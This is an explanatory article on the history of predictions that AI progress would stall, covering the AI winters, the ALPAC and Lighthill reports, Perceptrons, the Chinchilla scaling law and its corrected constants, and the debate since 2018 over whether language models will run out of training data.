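# Predictions that AI progress would stall, and the debate over running out of training data

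## What a winter, a stall and a shortage of data would each mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that otherwise require human thought. The field got its name in the mid-1950s, and since the 1960s critics have repeatedly predicted that its progress was about to stop. Research funding did collapse in the late 1980s, and most popular histories count an earlier collapse in the 1970s. The latest prediction concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from text that people have written, and the argument is that they will soon have nothing new to learn from because the supply of text is limited. Were the earlier critics right, and is the argument about data any different from theirs?

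An *AI winter* is a period of years in which funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply. A *capability stall* is a period in which the best AI systems stop improving, whatever happens to funding. A shortage of data is binding when developers would train on more text if they could get it, and their models are worse without it. People who speak of a *data wall* make the stronger claim that a lack of new training data will at some point stop models from improving, and so cause a stall. Budgets and conference attendance are evidence about a winter, and test scores are evidence about a stall, but neither kind of evidence is a good guide to the other condition.

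### The 1984 panel

The phrase "AI winter" goes back to a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The AI business was booming. Startups were selling expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with specialists, and the American and Japanese governments were funding large computing projects. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the panel, opened by describing a worst case five years ahead. In it, the American military's Strategic Computing Initiative fails because its self-driving vehicles do not work, Japan's Fifth Generation project makes no progress, every startup goes out of business, big companies lose interest, and researchers rush to rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow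 an atomic war. He added that he did not think this, or even a milder version, was very likely.

*The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), the panel transcript by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, shows that the panelists disagreed about how research funding might be lost. Popular accounts credit the panel with describing a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, whose cuts end serious research. But Roger Schank, also of Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and thought the damage would come through big business. He said large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. He expected the groups to deliver less than their managers expected, and the companies' presidents to then complain about AI to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, who control the research money. John McDermott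 of Carnegie Mellon, the other McDermott on the panel, doubted that any such chain existed. He considered four kinds of mistaken expectation a customer might have and concluded that in each case a disappointed customer would end up better informed, with no reason to cut off research.

John McDermott turned out to be wrong. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh finds that by the end of the decade the worst case was coming true much as Drew McDermott had described it. The evidence partly supports Schank's mechanism. Companies did give up on expert systems, mostly because the systems needed expensive specialists to maintain them, but general budget cuts in Washington, which didn't depend on company presidents being angry, also played a part.

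### Each without the others

The panel worried that a winter would also bring a stall, but the years that followed are the best evidence that a winter can come without one. In *Between the Booms*, his Communications of the ACM column on that period, Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from a peak in 1986 and bottomed out around 1999. The systems improved even as interest declined. In 1984 IBM had a speech recogniser that ran on a mainframe and needed a night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary home computers could take usable dictation of continuous speech, and banks had cheque-reading machines built on neural networks, the ancestors of today's language models. That winter also had nothing to do with a shortage of data, since expert systems ran on rules that people wrote by hand, often only a few hundred.

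Schank also described how AI research might stall while funding was plentiful. An official of ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had told him that the agency had more money for scientific research than there were researchers to spend it on. Commercial work was drawing people away from the unsolved problems, and Schank feared a "dark ages" of AI just when funding was most generous. He had no measurements to support this impression, but a shortage of researchers could cause a stall even in a well-funded field.

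A shortage of data can occur without a winter or a stall, as it did at IBM in the 1970s. IBM's speech group wanted to learn the patterns of English from large amounts of text instead of writing grammar rules, but hardly any English existed in machine-readable form. The group collected some from various places, then found 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. This overcame the shortage, and the group's speech recogniser improved.

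Even a winter may be hard to identify, because funding and interest can move in opposite directions. In the 1970s the American military attached more conditions to its AI funding, which hurt a few famous laboratories. Yet the main American society for AI researchers at the time grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Haigh uses this growth to argue in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the field as a whole was thriving.

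The three events could still be connected. A shortage of text could slow the improvement of models, which could frighten investors and bring on a winter. Each link needs its own evidence, and researchers have worked out the mathematics only for the first, between the supply of text and the improvement of models.

### How a language model uses text

A language model reads text in pieces called *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts the average token at about 0.8 of an English word. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next would have received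 a higher probability, and repeats the process with more text. At this stage, the model learns about grammar, geography or chemistry only because doing so helps it predict the next token.

The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A perfect model would score 0, and a loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a chance of about one in seven. Loss is useful because it falls smoothly as models grow, but a small change in loss need not mean a small change in what a model can do.

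An *epoch* is one full pass over the training text. A model trained for three epochs on a dataset of one trillion tokens processes three trillion tokens, but only one trillion of them are unique. Arguments about running out of text depend on the number of unique tokens and on how much the second and third passes improve the model.

### The scaling law

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The one behind most of the debate about data comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this to the results:

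L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, since text isn't fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text, and only more text shrinks it.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points behind the 2022 constants by reading the colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the constants did not fit them. The original team later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The 2022 paper had also rounded the results too far. The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. B is especially uncertain, with a standard error of 1,293, so the later decimals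 in what follows are not very reliable.

The computing needed for training is usually approximated as C = 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a fixed C, a developer who trains a larger model must train it on less text. *Compute-optimal training* is the split that gives the lowest loss, where one per cent more parameters would help as much as one per cent more text. In their experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues found that point at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their fitted formula implied about 70, but with the corrected constants it also gives about 20.

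A model of 70 billion parameters therefore needs 20 × 70 billion = 1.4 trillion tokens, and training it takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues built this model and called it Chinchilla. Training it took the same amount of computing as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

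With D fixed at 20N, C equals 120N², so the model and the text both grow with the square root of the computing. If the developer has ten times as much computing, both grow by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten, to some 220 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens.

### Why this made data a possible limit

Developers had previously followed a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, which recommended using a tenfold increase in computing to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. After four such increases, a developer following that advice would need about ten times as much text, compared with a hundred times as much under the later rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Most of the largest models before 2022 were trained on around 300 billion tokens whatever their size, so text hardly seemed scarce. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model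 would need 21.2 trillion tokens at one trillion parameters and 216.2 trillion at ten trillion. Companies cannot expand the supply of human writing by ordering more of it, as they can with chips.

The formula can be used to estimate the loss if the text does not grow. The table uses the corrected constants and starts at Chinchilla's computing budget. In one column of losses, the text grows by the 20-token rule. In the other, the text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens and all the extra computing goes into a larger model.

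| Computing (Chinchilla = 1) | Text needed by the 20-token rule | Loss if text grows | Loss if text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 4.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.929 |
| 100 | 14 trillion tokens | 1.886 | 1.909 |
| 10,000 | 140 trillion tokens | 1.848 | 1.896 |

After the first tenfold increase, the developer with no new text still gets about 85% of the improvement. The gap then widens, and with the text frozen no model of any size can get below 1.892, because the penalty for limited text stays the same. On this formula, a shortage seems to slow progress gradually rather than stop it abruptly. The last row is an illustration, not a forecast, because it extends the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to, and the frozen column would require a model with 700 trillion parameters.

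According to Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a web article on the replication, the popular blog post "chinchilla's wild implications" used the faulty 2022 constants to illustrate the idea that developers might be running out of data. Those constants put Chinchilla's penalty for limited text at about 0.14, while the corrected ones put it at 0.075. The early warning correctly identified limited data as a problem but made it look nearly twice as large as it was.

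Practice since then has instead increased the demand for text. The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it ignores what a model costs to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now go far above the ratio to get a small model that is cheap to use. This *overtraining* uses more text for a model of a given size than the rule would. Villalobos and colleagues compared that demand with the *effective stock*, the amount of usable text after removing poor text and allowing for useful repetition. They projected that training sets would roughly match the stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

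Their paper also lists ways to continue past that point, including *synthetic data*, which is training data that a model or simulator produces, rather than a record of what people wrote or what happened in the world. One kind is *rewriting*, in which a language model restates an existing document in another form and developers train on the result. The danger is *model collapse*, a loss of variety and accuracy when successive generations of models train on earlier models' output.

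*Reinforcement learning* relies even less on human text. A system tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that score well. When an automatic check computes the score, such as whether a program passes its tests, the score is called a *verifiable reward*. The system learns from its own attempts, often inside a *training environment* (a simulated workplace, program or game), so the supply of training data depends more on good tasks and computing than on how much people have written. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula covers neither method, because they fitted it to models that learned by predicting existing text, without completing a full pass through it.

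## The two AI winters and what the critics of the time got right

AI researchers have twice promised far more than they could deliver and then lost funding. People who expect today's progress to stop can point to that record. Popular histories date the two winters from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to about 2000, although Haigh's figures on the field's growth in the 1970s cast doubt on the first. In both periods, critics gave technical reasons why the methods of the day would not work, and they were mostly right about those methods.

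### The promises

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that "five, perhaps three years hence" computers might be able to do this for important subjects in several languages. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and translated 49 sentences that its makers had picked in advance.

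Herbert Simon, who had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted in 1957 that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem in the same period. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would "substantially be solved". *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), a survey for Britain's Science Research Council, cites letters from respected scientists who still thought an all-purpose intelligence possible in the 1980s and a machine more intelligent than people possible by 2000.

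A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The roboticist Hans Moravec later blamed overpromising on the way researchers applied for money. He said researchers who had promised too much in one proposal to the Pentagon's research agency felt unable to promise less in the next.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

American agencies had funded machine translation for about ten years when they asked the National Academy of Sciences for independent advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964. The committee's 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, concluded that no computer had produced a useful translation of general scientific text without human help, and that none was "in immediate prospect".

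The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system translated the Russian for guinea pigs, which literally means "sea piglets", as "the maritime piglets". Another turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words for cell and tissue also mean cage and fabric. To choose the right meaning, a program needs some way of using the fact that the article is about biology. Hutchins (2014) describes how researchers grew disillusioned as they met such "semantic barriers" and saw no straightforward way past them.

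ALPAC also cited a study in which people who read raw machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Even after a human editor had corrected the machine's output, comprehension was 13% lower. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 from outside translators. A government translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for better work, and in an average month it used only about 300 of the 4,000 translators it had under contract.

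The committee unfairly invited readers to compare the four samples with sentences from the 1954 demonstration, which read better. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this perhaps a major flaw, because the demonstration program handled only a restricted set of sentences and two of the four later systems were still experimental. He also doubts the committee's much-repeated figure of $20 million spent over ten years, which included conferences, the committee's own costs, research abroad and military grants that went partly on computer equipment. He estimates that American spending on machine translation research was closer to $12–13 million.

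Funding did fall, though part of the decline came before the report. Hutchins notes that the Georgetown project had received nothing since 1963, and that projects at Harvard and two other universities had also ended. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, describes the "virtual elimination" of government support but calls the cut timely, because the existing programs had largely exhausted the methods then available. He adds, however, that scientists at two laboratories with working systems had chosen machine translation when offered either human or machine translation. The committee gave little weight to such readers, who evidently preferred machine translation despite its faults.

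ALPAC's members thought a sudden success in machine translation very unlikely, but they did not forecast that it was hopeless in the long run, as people now remember. They wanted basic research to continue "in the name of science". Their chairman, John Pierce, proposed spending $2.5–3 million a year on the computer study of language, more than the roughly $2 million a year that, by the committee's figure, the government had been spending on machine translation and related work. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical, but that nobody could say when. Researchers meanwhile turned to more modest aims, and *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001) describes a move towards tools for translators and systems that relied on human assistance.

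### Perceptrons and the limit of one layer

Critics next targeted the *perceptron*, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. A perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. It learns by adjusting the weights after mistakes. Rosenblatt thought that perceptrons might eventually learn, make decisions and translate languages.

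In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights had severe limits. The standard illustration is "exclusive or", or XOR, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The perceptron must then satisfy four conditions:

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
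|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than t, which contradicts the last row. No choice of weights works, however many training examples there are.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and an output unit responds to the first signal only when the second is absent. Researchers already knew this in the 1960s, but they had no good way to train such a network, because the training examples give the correct final output but not what each unit in the middle should do. Minsky and Papert wrote that, in their intuitive judgement, extending the work to several layers would be "sterile", though they said it was important to find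 out whether this was right.

The proof was correct, but later work on training networks with several layers showed that the judgement was wrong. In 1974 Paul Werbos described in his Harvard thesis how to train such networks by the method now called *backpropagation*, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Backpropagation replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve. It then works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how a small change to each weight would alter that error, which gives a correction for the middle layers too. Developers still train language models with this method.

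Neural network researchers struggled to find money in the 1970s and early 1980s, partly because of *Perceptrons*. But funders could still support the programs built on logic and rules that Minsky preferred, so the loss fell on one approach and not on AI as a whole. Minsky can't be classed simply as an optimist or a sceptic, because he was too hopeful about AI in 1967 and too pessimistic about neural networks two years later.

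### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician, famous for his work on fluids. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, wanted an outsider's opinion of AI, and he spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. He found some respectable results in practical automation and in computer models of the nervous system. He thought the "bridge" between these two areas, which mostly meant building general-purpose robots and problem-solving programs, had failed. He doubted that AI was a single subject without that bridge.

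Lighthill singled out the *combinatorial explosion* as the general cause: the number of ways to combine things grows very rapidly as the number of things increases. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that tries every possibility must examine 35 × 35 = 1,225 continuations to look ahead one move for each side, and each further pair of moves multiplies the total by 1,225. At a million positions a second, looking three moves ahead for each side takes half an hour, four takes 26 days and five takes 87 years. A computer a thousand times faster could not look even one more move ahead for each side in the same time. Lighthill made the same point about theorem-proving programs, where the explosion rapidly cancelled the benefit of faster computers.

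Lighthill observed that the successful programs worked because people had put a great deal of their own knowledge into them. Dendral could infer a molecule's structure from mass-spectrometer readings because its developers had studied the chemistry in detail. Lighthill admired a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table top. But even on a large computer it conversed slowly, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat attempts to extend it to wider subjects. Winograd's approach never scaled up to general conversation.

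John McCarthy of Stanford, who had given AI its name, objected in his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the explosion "from the beginning", and that a heuristic, in the usual meaning of the word, is a device for reducing it. Chess programmers already had one. Once a program has found a reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. If it tries moves in the best possible order, looking five moves ahead for each side takes about 2 × 35⁵, or 105 million, positions instead of 35¹⁰, which cuts the time from 87 years to less than two minutes. The growth is still exponential, so Lighthill had identified a real obstacle, but programs could search much deeper than a count of all possible moves suggests.

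McCarthy also said that Lighthill had left out AI's main scientific aim, the study of how any problem solver, human or machine, can represent and use information. Lighthill had praised an automatic aircraft landing system as an example of what ordinary engineering could do. McCarthy answered that the system relied on radio signals and a clear, straight runway, and that an aircraft would need AI to find and land on a dirt strip that might have cows on it.

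However, he conceded that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and published a paper without explaining how the program worked. Others, he wrote, had announced general theories of intelligence and predicted when computers would reach certain goals. He called AI "only moderately successful" so far. He had also bet the chess master David Levy £250 that a program would beat Levy in a match by 1978. He lost the bet, although the program Levy beat that year won one of the games.

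The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), as published by the council, also includes comments on the survey by four British researchers. One of them, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, discussed what AI had contributed to psychology. Another, Donald Michie of Edinburgh, argued with Lighthill in a televised debate that May, alongside McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory.

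Lighthill refused to speculate beyond 2000, so his forecasts are unusually easy to check. He rightly endorsed the view that general systems able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century. He also expected the field to break up within 25 years as its parts joined other disciplines. This was partly right, since by the mid-2000s many researchers avoided the name AI and called their work machine learning or informatics. His judgements of particular tasks held up less well. He described handwriting recognition as "completely out of reach" and thought that programs could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. The cheque readers and dictation programs of the 1990s proved him wrong. They learned from examples, whereas he had mostly been looking at programs that people wrote by hand.

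The British government ended support for AI at most universities, and research continued at only a few, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme. Lighthill had predicted that repeated failures in general robotics would damage the field's prestige and eventually its funding. Because his own report helped cause the loss of funding, that loss is weak evidence that he had judged the science correctly.

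In the United States the pressure came mainly from Congress. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the Pentagon's research agency to fund work with a direct military purpose. The agency cancelled a $3 million-a-year speech-recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon University, reportedly because the system understood English only when the speaker used words in a particular order. Yet successful commercial products later used methods from the Carnegie Mellon group, and by 2001 the market for speech recognition had reached $4 billion.

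### The collapse of 1987

The second boom had paying customers. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to configure computer orders, and by one estimate it saved the company $40 million in six years. By 1985 corporations were spending over $1 billion a year on AI, mostly on in-house AI departments. Many researchers and companies wrote their programs in Lisp, a programming language McCarthy had invented, and ran them on *Lisp machines*, expensive computers designed for it.

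The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, and an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared in about a year. Accounts of the second winter often begin with this collapse, but it is poor evidence about AI methods. Lisp machines lost their market because general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others had become fast enough to run the same programs at a lower price.

Expert systems had deeper faults. They could not learn, which made them expensive to maintain, and by the early 1990s even XCON's upkeep cost too much. They also made absurd mistakes when a case fell outside their rules. Logicians had described the underlying difficulty years earlier. A rule such as "birds fly" needs exceptions for penguins, broken wings, cages and so on, and nobody can list them all in advance.

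Governments had also set their targets too high. In 1981 Japan's trade ministry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which was supposed to produce machines that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people. The project had met none of these aims when it ended in 1992. The American response, the Strategic Computing Initiative, had spent $100 million on 92 projects by 1985. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took charge of the DARPA office that ran it. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming", thought that AI was not "the next wave" in computing and cut AI funding severely. The programme never produced the promised self-driving vehicle. But a planning tool called DART, which organised transport in the 1991 Gulf War, saved so much that DARPA said it had repaid thirty years of spending on AI.

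The table scores the critics on their diagnosis of the methods, what happened to funding, and the long-run forecast they made or implied.

| Critic | Diagnosis of the methods | Funding | Long-run forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC, 1966 | Right: the programs could not use context to choose meanings | Fell for American machine translation, partly before the report | Right that success was not near; it did not rule out later success |
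| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Right for a single layer | Scarce for neural networks, partly because of the book | Wrong about several layers |
| Lighthill, 1972 | Right about general programs written by hand | Fell sharply in Britain | Right about general systems before 2000; wrong about speech and handwriting |
| Schwartz, 1987 | Right about expert systems | Fell, because he cut it | Defensible for a decade, wrong after that |

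### From two cases to a rule

The two past winters give a sceptic some reason to expect the present boom to end in another, but two cases do not support much confidence. Suppose that every boom has the same unknown chance of ending in a winter, and that all values of that chance are equally likely at the outset. Laplace's rule of succession then estimates the chance for the present boom as (winters + 1)/(booms + 2). Two winters in two booms give 3/4. If Haigh is right that the 1970s had no general winter, the estimate is 2/4, the same as with no history at all. The record therefore raises the estimate only if the 1970s count as a winter.

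Even 3/4 is too high, because the two failures were not independent. Both booms relied heavily on hand-written rules and knowledge, and the same Pentagon agency supplied much of the US funding.

The record supports the prediction of a capability stall even less. Lighthill reported in 1972 that speech recognition worked only for very small vocabularies, but by 1976 a Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy could handle about 1,000 words. Chess programs also improved during the 1970s, and speech and handwriting recognition improved during the 1990s. Some methods stopped improving, much as the critics had said they would, but other researchers were working on methods the critics had overlooked or dismissed, most clearly backpropagation. In 1997, well into the second winter, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published "Long Short-Term Memory," which described a neural network that could retain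 information over long sequences. The network later became a standard tool for speech and translation.

Like the limit that Minsky and Papert proved, a limit on the supply of text could be real and still restrict only one way of training a model. Sceptics would also need an argument that no other way will work, and the critics of the 1960s to the 1980s seldom had one. Their opponents could not say when success would come. Yngve was right that machine translation would eventually work, but a funder in 1966 could hardly plan around a success decades away.

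The two winters had only some causes in common. Brittle methods contributed to both, since translation programs and expert systems failed in similar ways on cases their programmers had not foreseen. A lack of computing power held back the work of the 1960s and 1970s, as Winograd's slow conversations about blocks show, but cheap computing power ruined the makers of Lisp machines. Paying users were scarce before 1980. The American government's entire translation bill was about $13 million a year, so even a perfect translation program would have saved it little. The expert-system companies found customers but lost many of them. ChatGPT had over 100 million users by January 2023, far more than either earlier boom had.

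In the earlier cases, a few officials could also cut off much of the money. Three agencies paid for most American work on machine translation, one council dominated the funding of British university research, and Schwartz ran a single office. Their decisions show how vulnerable the field was to funders changing their minds, but not how close its methods were to their limits.

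## Predictions since 2012 that AI progress would stall, and how they turned out

The boom that produced today's language models began in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet easily won ImageNet, a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Its success made *deep learning*, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, the leading method in AI. By 2018 critics were warning that deep learning was nearly exhausted, and similar warnings have come every year or two since.

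Critics have made three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that progress will stop. The second is that deep learning alone, however much it improves, cannot reach human-level intelligence, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The third is that particular faults, such as unreliability and invented facts, will persist in larger models. Rising test scores refute a claim that progress has stopped, but they don't show that deep learning alone can reach AGI. A model can also get better at mathematics while still inventing facts.

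### Marcus's case in 2018

In January 2018 Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, set out the sceptics' case at length in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018). He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and listed ten weaknesses. He argued that many of them arise because networks do well on cases that lie between the examples they have seen, but badly on cases outside that range.

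He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones. The networks could then copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on all the odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had only learned to put a 0 in the last place. They turned 15 (1111) into 14 (1110), for example. Adding more units or layers did not help.

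Marcus found the same weakness in the systems of 2017. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. A program that played the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning for common-sense questions, such as whether a person can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

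Chatbots now answer such questions routinely. *Unsupervised learning*, one of the remedies Marcus discussed, made this possible. In unsupervised learning, a system learns from raw data that nobody has labelled. Pretraining on text works this way, because the next word serves as the label. Marcus noted that Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, favoured the method. He thought it useful but underrated it, doubting that it would fix the weaknesses he had described.

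He also warned of an AI winter if driverless cars disappointed people as chatbots had, saying the whole field "could be in for a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding". The cars did miss their deadlines, but no such downturn followed in the next few years.

### The winter that critics expected around 2020

Filip Piekniewski, an AI researcher, was more confident. In May 2018 he wrote in *AI winter is well on its way* that a winter was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later". By October the post had nearly a quarter of a million views, according to his follow-up, *AI winter* (2018).

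Piekniewski took some of his evidence from signs of waning enthusiasm. Andrew Ng, a prominent champion of deep learning, tweeted 0.80 times a day in 2016 but only 0.26 times a day in early 2018, and LeCun had stopped running Facebook's AI research to become the company's chief AI scientist. Piekniewski's technical argument was better. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, and he supposed that newer networks had a thousand times as many without being a thousand times as capable. Image classifiers had stopped improving at around 100 times the computing used for AlexNet. He concluded that more computing was of little use without far more data, which in practice only simulated games could supply.

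But he also described ImageNet as effectively solved, and a nearly solved test can't show whether a larger network is more capable. Ordinary text turned out to supply the data he thought was missing. Two weeks after his post, OpenAI published the first GPT, a language model pretrained on books.

Piekniewski compared predicting an AI winter to predicting a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen eventually but impossible to time. No evidence can refute a forecast without a date, because a believer can always wait longer. The only part of his forecast that can be tested is his claim that the winter would come "sooner", which was wrong.

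Bloomberg, Forbes and other outlets covered Piekniewski's post in 2018, and more press coverage followed at the end of 2019. In January 2020, the BBC's *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an 'AI winter'?* reported that hype might soon cool, and cited the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio's view that some companies had overstated AI's abilities. Slashdot's *Are We on the Cusp of an 'AI Winter'?* (2020) quotes more of the article, in which the roboticist Noel Sharkey preferred the term "AI autumn" and some researchers rejected "winter" because billions were still going into the field. In March, AIhub (2020) had seven experts discuss the winter claims.

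Some coverage went further than the researchers did. Mind Matters (2019) said that scientists at the NeurIPS conference had "admitted that the end is near". Its evidence was a remark by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who compared the field to a dog that had caught the car, meaning that deep learning had succeeded and researchers were unsure what to do next. A month later, Mind Matters (2020) expected neither a winter nor robot overlords. *AI Winter Sets In*, a newsletter piece from DeepLearning.AI, had seen "little sign of impending winter" even though Google's DeepMind laboratory had cost its parent company $570 million. Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, had a stake in continued AI progress. The piece was still right, as OpenAI published GPT-3, the direct ancestor of ChatGPT, in May 2020.

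### "Hitting a wall", 2022 to 2025

In March 2022 Marcus wrote *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* for the magazine Nautilus. The essay is mostly about trust and understanding, but in it he also wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits". He argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that predicting words was a poor measure of comprehension. He cited research in which larger models had faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. A program built on hand-written symbols and rules had beaten the best deep-learning entries by three to one. When he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis told GPT-3 about a person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, it continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die.

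That same month Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the test of 57 subjects, and a year later GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. Most of the essay fits that description, but some of the text supports reading the title as a forecast.

The investor William Eden thought AI systems were too unreliable and would not get much better, mostly because of limits on hardware. *The prospect of an AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises and disputes his view, and puts the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%. It defines a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global AI investment, which makes its forecast unusually easy to check.

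The next warnings, in November 2024, were harder to dismiss because they came from inside the laboratories. The Information reported that some OpenAI employees who had tested the company's next model, Orion, found that it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similarly disappointing results at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Marcus wrote on his blog that language models "have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns".

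The corrected scaling law predicts diminishing returns from every increase in computing. The first tenfold increase beyond Chinchilla lowers the loss by 0.053, and the next lowers it by only 0.035. Observing diminishing returns is therefore no evidence of a stall.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and charged 30 times as much per word of input as it did for GPT-4o. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5 solved 36.7% of the problems in a mathematics competition and GPT-4o solved 9.3%. But o3-mini, a cheaper model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, solved 87.3%. Pretraining a larger model still helped, but developers had found a cheaper way to improve. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his November 2026 newsletter, *AI #196*, that OpenAI has since published a series showing that the *perplexity* of its pretrained models has improved over time. Perplexity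 is e raised to the power of the loss, so pretraining has apparently kept improving too. The plateau Sutskever described may have been real for the methods of 2024, but it was not permanent.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had compared it to an expert with a doctorate, but Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". So many users missed the older model's manner that OpenAI restored that model within days. Goldman (2025) wrote in October, in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, that the temperature was nevertheless dropping. GPT-5 disappointed people partly because OpenAI had released several reasoning models since GPT-4, so it was only a modest improvement on the latest of them, though a large one on GPT-4.

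### How the claims turned out

In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported that LeCun maintains that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, Stanford's long-running study of AI concluded in November that scaling is hitting limits.

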